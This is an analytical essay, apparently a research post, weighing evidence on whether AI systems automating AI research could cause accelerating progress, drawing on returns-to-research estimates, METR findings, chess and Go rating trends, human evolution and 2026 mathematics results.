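The third and fourth rows are hard to tell apart at first. When r is 0.8 and the number of chips keeps growing, the pace rises for years before settling at four times the old rate, whereas when r is 1.2 it never settles. After one year both are at 2.6 times the old rate, and the difference becomes obvious only in the third year. Accelerating progress during a rapid expansion of computing power is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1, even if AIs are doing all the work.

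A period in which computing power and staff stopped growing would be much more informative. Progress would keep speeding up if r were above 1 and start to slow if it were below 1. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, though a shortage might have the same effect. Otherwise, someone would have to record every important input, including the work of AIs, and check whether progress was accelerating by more than growth in outside inputs could explain.

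METR's public data aren't yet enough to tell any of these cases apart with confidence. Its estimate of 1.9 is a single average for about a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace rose or fell within that year. Even the fading boost in the first row would average about 1.5 over its first year, which is at the bottom of METR's range. The redacted evidence may be more informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's forecast covers only the next year, and in both the third and fourth rows, progress would keep speeding up over that year.

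### What an extra point must be worth

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer the question without waiting. Their threshold of about 15 per cent more research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, mentioned earlier, comes from this formula:

required increase per point = 1 / (returns to research × 6.5)

The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with their training computation. A 1 per cent gain in effective compute adds about 0.065 points, so one more point requires a gain of about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, so the returns to research equal 1, and a 15 per cent gain in efficiency requires 15 per cent more cumulative research. Unless the extra point increases research effort by at least 15 per cent, the next point will take longer.

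Increases of this size would compound to almost 12-fold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 (e^(16/6.5) = 11.7). Anthropic's engineers reported a much smaller, fourfold gain, which works out to the 9 per cent a point given earlier (ln(4)/16).

The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff and is probably too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to explain whether the survey mostly captured general impressions, and suggested that an outside group run such surveys instead. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over 16 points.

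Total research effort also grows by less than engineers' productivity. If people's work and computing power each count for half, a fourfold gain in productivity only doubles research effort. That doubling amounts to about 4 per cent a point, less than a third of the threshold.

But the threshold is uncertain. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho thinks most likely, and research input still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1. To reach the threshold, an extra point would then have to add only 7 per cent to research effort. The reported 9 per cent would be enough, but the more cautious 4 per cent would not. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also contradict the calculation's assumption that better algorithms help equally at every size of training run. Cunningham and colleagues call their result a rough calculation and say they have almost no evidence on how research effort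 responds to better AI.

They published it in September, two months before METR's assessment. The newer reports of a 12-fold gain in productivity seem to match the required 11.7-fold gain almost exactly, but Anthropic's models have also improved since the fourfold report in April. If they gained 29 points a year on a similar scale, they would have gained about 15 points by October. A rise from fourfold to 12-fold over 15 points is about 7 per cent a point, slightly below the earlier figure. AI would be helping much more because it was much more capable, and each point would add about the same percentage as before.

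That comparison is very rough because it combines two informal reports and two versions of the index. As before, the average could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The November evidence makes it more likely that AI is already a major cause of faster progress at Anthropic. In September, the evidence for this was mostly self-reports. METR's public findings still don't show how much research effort rose with each point.

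AI progress might also accelerate only in some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could speed up work with quick, clear results, such as optimising code, but help less with research that needs taste or long-term vision. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI, so it could accelerate without similar progress in other abilities. This is hard to rule out from METR's results because METR focuses on well-specified tasks.

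### What researchers and forecasters expected

A year before METR's assessment, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AIs to follow roughly the same path, first becoming very good at programming and then taking over more and more of the research.

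They disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This could be because company researchers had seen more of the technology, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work at those companies. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, some of them because they had published on self-improving AI, so the proportions don't represent AI researchers in general. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth that eventually needed no human help, which someone could expect without thinking that r is above 1.

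One company researcher looked forward to a tool that would make coding five times as fast. A little over a year later, Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain in their work overall. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AIs that are best at research for themselves, which would make outside measurement even harder.

Forecasters considered a large acceleration unlikely. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median of 8 per cent. METR saw signs that some participants had misunderstood the question.

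Fourteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's speed-up was a little under a doubling, with the top of the range close to a tripling. The estimate covers only one company, but the forecast period still had years left. The experts and superforecasters now look too cautious, unless the speed-up was a one-off boost that fades.

Some recent forecasts are bolder. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI able to build its own successor without help. This is a prediction about automation, and it could come true even if each successor took longer to build than the last. Cotra goes further and calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each gain in ability would have to speed up research more than the remaining problems slowed it down, even after the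 AIs had become better researchers than any person.

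## Whether exponents measured so far will hold above human level

Cotra's extrapolation continues past the point at which AIs become better researchers than anyone alive, and nobody has measured the exponents there. Most estimates of r for AI describe people improving systems less capable than themselves. Many also measure how easily developers can repeat something they have already achieved. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 was far below human ability, and the work needed to reach a new level above human ability could follow a different pattern.

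Applying the estimates to smarter-than-human designers assumes that improvements keep getting harder at the same rate and that these designers gain as much design ability from added intelligence as they do in the models. Either assumption could fail on its own. In the earlier example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the acceleration would end if β rose to 0.7 or if λ fell to 0.4. If β instead fell to 0.3, r would rise from 1.2 to 2.

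### Why human level might make no difference

Jones's equation has no term for human ability. The size of the human brain evolved under pressures such as its energy use and the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a large head. Those pressures have no obvious connection with how hard it is to find a better learning algorithm, so we might expect finding one to keep getting harder at a smooth rate as AI passes human level.

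Measured ability has also risen smoothly with computing power. Tenfold more training computation has added about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for both weak and strong models. Cunningham and colleagues think that improvements in algorithms have also kept roughly the same effect on ability. But this evidence covers only one link in the loop, which is how much ability a laboratory gains from a more efficient algorithm. It doesn't show how much research the next algorithm will take.

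A pattern can also fail after holding for a very long time, as happened with the accelerating population growth that Christiano cited. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size over the last million years. The rate peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. It fell because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, so better technology stopped producing more people, and not because ideas had suddenly become harder to find. Even a careful fit of the equation to the earlier data would have given no warning of this.

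### Games after the best human players lost

Games are the easiest place to look for a break in the trend at human level, because programs passed the best human players long ago and were rated both before and after. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to computing power and chess ratings from 1957 to 2019, and Felten graphed the ratings of the best programs from the 1980s to 2018. Neither trend shows an obvious bend around 1997. At Felten's rate of 50 Elo points a year, programs needed about 17 years to get from a strong club player's rating of 2,000 to Kasparov's peak of about 2,850, and they kept gaining at a similar rate afterwards.

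A straight line in Elo doesn't prove that the exponents stayed the same, since computers were getting faster and developers were doing more work throughout. But a large change in the exponents at human level would have bent the line unless the inputs had changed at the same time by just enough to offset it.

Chess programs of that period mainly searched through possible moves, so they never depended much on human examples. Go is a better test, because the first version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from games between strong human players. DeepMind rated the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3,739, and a version that played online about ten months later at 4,858. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, then beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none, showing that human games, though a useful start, were not necessary.

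Chess and Go differ from designing minds in ways that weaken the comparison. Live Science points out that both games are finite, while mathematics has no limit to its range or depth, and AI design may have no limit either. The rules of a game also determine who won, so a program can generate as much reliable feedback as its computing time allows.

### What Stockfish can show

The chess estimate of r, about 0.83, comes entirely from above human level, since Erdil and colleagues used data on Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. A commercial program had already beaten the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. Extending Felten's trend back from the best program of 2016 implies a rating of about 3,200 for the best program of 2013, more than 300 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak.

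In two other fields in the same study, linear programming and satisfiability, computers were also far better than people at large problems well before the study's data begin. The central estimates of r for the three fields range from 0.83 to 3.5. They don't suggest that returns generally collapse once software outperforms people, but they don't point to a common value of r either.

Whether Stockfish's r suggests lower returns above human level depends on how r is estimated. The central estimate for Stockfish is lower than those for computer vision and language models. But Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, and simply dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. The same shortcut gives 1.45 for computer vision, which reverses the order of the two fields.

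The careful estimate is lower because it uses changes in the pace of progress as well as the averages. It gives β of about 0.48 and λ of about 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency made the next percentage gain 1.39 times as hard, while doubling the number of tests made progress only 1.31 times as fast. If these values are right, tests that grow by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent in the long run, and Stockfish's rapid progress was temporary. The data can't rule out that developers ran more tests when progress looked promising, which would distort both values.

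Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020 also shows the risk of extrapolating from past progress. The program was already well above human level, and its strength jumped above the earlier trend. When Erdil and colleagues simulated progress with their fitted equation, jumps of that size were uncommon, even though they had included this one in the data. A forecaster with only pre-2020 data would have had even less reason to expect it.

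People can keep improving a system that far outperforms them, as they have with the chess engine Stockfish, because they don't have to judge its moves themselves. A developer proposes a change, Stockfish plays many games with and without it, and the results determine whether the change is kept.

Stockfish's record is evidence about the first assumption, in one narrow field. It doesn't test the second, because it can't show how much more a smarter designer achieves. Stockfish doesn't write its own code, and its better chess didn't make its developers better programmers.

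### Reasons to expect a break

AI research often has no equivalent of those games. A company can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. In the meantime, it relies on the opinions of experienced people. Once an AI's proposals are better than its reviewers', the reviewers may no longer be able to tell an excellent plan from a plausible one. Training on their opinions would then reward proposals that seem good to them, whether or not they are. Progress could slow on tasks that are hard to check while continuing on the rest. If the loop needed both kinds of task, the output exponent would fall.

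Human writing may also become less useful, because hardly any of the text language models learn from contains work better than the best people can do. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the data they have. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without human data, but Go has a clear measure of success. In fields without one, AIs that produce their own training data still need some way to tell which of it is correct.

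Some kinds of improvement have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving that code can at most double its speed. An AI that becomes a superb programmer might make all such gains within months, and then have to make progress on problems where better programming helps less. In Jones's equation this would look like a sudden rise in β.

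But research could also get easier. A person can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and read only a small part of the literature, so there may be useful designs that depend on too many interacting details for any person to find. If so, people would find improvements getting scarcer where a more capable designer would not, and β would be lower for AIs than the human record suggests. Nobody can estimate how many such designs exist from the record of what people have found.

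### Human evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that large gains in intelligence needn't take rapidly growing amounts of work. He contrasted this with what he called the "intelligence fizzle", in which the gain from research rises only with the logarithm of the effort. In that case, a thousand units of work give a gain of 3 (in base-10 logarithms). If an AI adds the 3 to its original thousand and tries again, it gains 3.001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

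Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't face returns like these. If it had, each major step towards human intelligence should have taken far longer than the one before, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This fits the fossil record, in which each step took something like two million years and brain volume went from roughly 450 cubic centimetres to 900 and then 1,350. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but expected a fuller analysis to reach about the same conclusion.

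If we measure intelligence by brain volume and assume that evolution worked at a constant rate, equal increases in volume over equal times imply a difficulty exponent of about 1. The output exponent could be much larger. *Homo erectus* made similar stone tools for more than a million years, while people with brains only 50% larger went to the Moon. Even if the larger brain made each individual just ten times as inventive, the output exponent would be 5.7, because 1.5 to the power 5.7 is about 10. With exponents like those, an intelligence explosion would be very hard to avoid.

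Most of the progress from hand axes to Moon rockets came from people inheriting more knowledge and from more people adding to it, not from larger brains. People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and they also made stone tools. If the larger brain by itself only doubled an individual's inventiveness, the output exponent would be 1.7. That is still above 1, but the factor of two is as much a guess as the factor of ten. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the larger brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge in the first place, but AIs can already learn from that knowledge, so they may not get the same benefit again.

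Equal times may not represent equal amounts of selection for intelligence, either. Once our ancestors had tools and language, individuals gained more from being intelligent, so natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly. The second step would then have taken more selection than the first, and intelligence would have been getting harder to improve even though the pace stayed steady.

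The evidence is also subject to a selection bias, which Yudkowsky discusses in a section of his paper. Only a species that has become intelligent can study how it did so. If a thousand lineages had started along the same path and all but one had got stuck, that one would still see no serious obstacles in its past.

Even with these objections, the evolutionary record is reasonable evidence against returns as poor as the logarithmic case, at least over the range that evolution covered. But that range ends at human level, so the record provides little evidence about whether the next equal step would be harder. The steps that are hard for engineers may also differ from those that were hard for evolution.

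### The mathematics results of 2026

In 2026, AIs began to outperform the best mathematicians, at least at solving open problems. In an Epoch AI interview about the hardest problems AI could solve, the mathematician Daniel Litt used the International Mathematical Olympiad as his baseline. The leading models had reached gold-medal standard in that contest, which is for secondary-school students, in 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AIs therefore went from the level of the best school students to beyond that of the best professionals in about 16 months, whereas chess programs took about 17 years to get from club player to champion.

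djbinder (2026) measured the change in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides a rough human baseline. It found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, a list of 100 problems would lose about one every year and a half. The recent pace is around 90 times as fast, though the two lists differ and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own.

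These results are strong evidence against a barrier at human level for work that can be checked. Nobody could have trained the models on the solutions, because none existed. The AIs also did more than find counterexamples to false conjectures, a task that might need more persistence than insight. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21 per cent, among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

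However, a 90-fold increase in solved problems doesn't imply a 90-fold increase in ability. Famous open problems are the ones that people have tried and failed to solve. A hundred of them might, for example, be spread evenly over a range of difficulty that begins just beyond the best mathematicians. If AI ability rises steadily and takes three years to cross that range, AIs will solve none of the problems until they surpass those mathematicians, and then about 33 a year. The number of solutions per year jumps, as in the apple-picking model, even though AI ability improves at the same pace throughout.

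The problems solved first are probably also the easiest for AI. The mathematician Tao (2026) says that AIs are using up good open problems faster than anyone can replace them. Mathematicians can always invent more problems, such as finding a particular distant digit of pi, but we would learn nothing from solving most of them.

Success rates depend heavily on which problems are selected. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9 per cent, and only 63 per cent of the 372 were complete solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 interesting problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AIs a budget of $300 for each. The answers had to be proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent.

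### From proving theorems to designing minds

Some AI research resembles mathematics, such as deriving better training methods, looking for faster algorithms and fixing code. An AI that is superhuman at proofs may also be superhuman at much of this work. For these tasks, the results are a good reason to think that the output exponent doesn't fall sharply at human level. But if such tasks made up only half of AI research, the overall gain under Tadepalli's formula would be at most about sixfold, however good the AIs became at them.

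The rest of the work needs evidence from the world. Better reasoning can't replace all tests of new AI designs, because nobody has a theory that predicts how well a new design will work. A proof needs no laboratory, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results took between $100 and $1,000 of computation, far less than a reliable test on a leading AI.

A theoretical advance can also be useless in practice. One of the new results is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the algorithm lowers an exponent from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a signal of a billion numbers, that would save far less than a billionth of the work, even if the new method had no overhead. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected the ideas behind them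 to be useful eventually if people or AIs came to understand them.

It also matters where the ideas came from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely unrelated problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". If much of the success comes from applying known tricks where nobody had thought to use them, it depends partly on centuries of human work. AI research has a much shorter literature to draw on, and the returns would fall once AIs had tried the promising combinations.

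Sauer also repeats the common view that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks each, so recombining known ideas is hardly a sign of inferior research. A more important difference between AIs and human researchers may be in choosing what to work on. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that Astra didn't create new branches of mathematics or pose interesting conjectures. People had chosen the problems and, by making them famous, had established that they were worth solving. Designers of minds have no such list of problems known to be worth solving. If AIs remained weak at finding good questions, their skill at answering them would speed up research only until the supply of good questions ran short, as Tao fears will happen in mathematics.

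### Early signs of a change

Researchers could test the second assumption directly with the chess program Stockfish. Its developers have more than ten years of records of improving it beyond human level, and they use games to determine which changes work. Researchers could give successive AIs the same number of tests and compare how much each improves the program. If more capable AIs improve it more, and the advantage keeps growing from one generation to the next, added intelligence is still increasing research output. If the gains level off once the AIs are better programmers than the human developers, the output exponent has probably fallen, at least in this field. The test would be cheap compared with training a leading model, but it would cover only one kind of research.

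Fixed sets of hard problems can give a similar warning, as long as nobody replaces the difficult ones. Adamczewski and Bloom give every AI the same problems and the same budget, so later scores should be comparable. A single good score would mean little, because a new AI may solve many problems of similar difficulty at once. Stronger evidence would be several generations in a row that each needed a larger increase in training computation than the last to solve ten more problems.

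Evaluators need to track the link between computing power and ability separately for different kinds of task. If tenfold more computation kept adding the usual amount on programming and mathematics but less and less on work that only experts can judge, that would suggest that human guidance was running out. Experts' scores would also become unreliable at that point, so evaluators would have to wait to see which research plans succeeded. They could extend the comparison of Claude's research choices with those of Anthropic's staff by recording how much computation the better choices saved, as well as how often each side made them.

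Cunningham and colleagues think the most important empirical task is arguably to keep estimating the strength of the whole loop and projecting when it might cross the threshold. They want AI companies to publish figures such as how much computation they use for training, how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances AI produces. Their estimate of a 9 per cent gain in research productivity per index point, against a required 15 per cent, combines models from more than a year. With figures for each new model, a rise in the gain would show up within a release or two. The 15 per cent threshold would also need updating, because it would rise if improvements suddenly got harder to find. A company that tracked only its researchers' productivity could then think it was approaching an explosion while moving further away from one.
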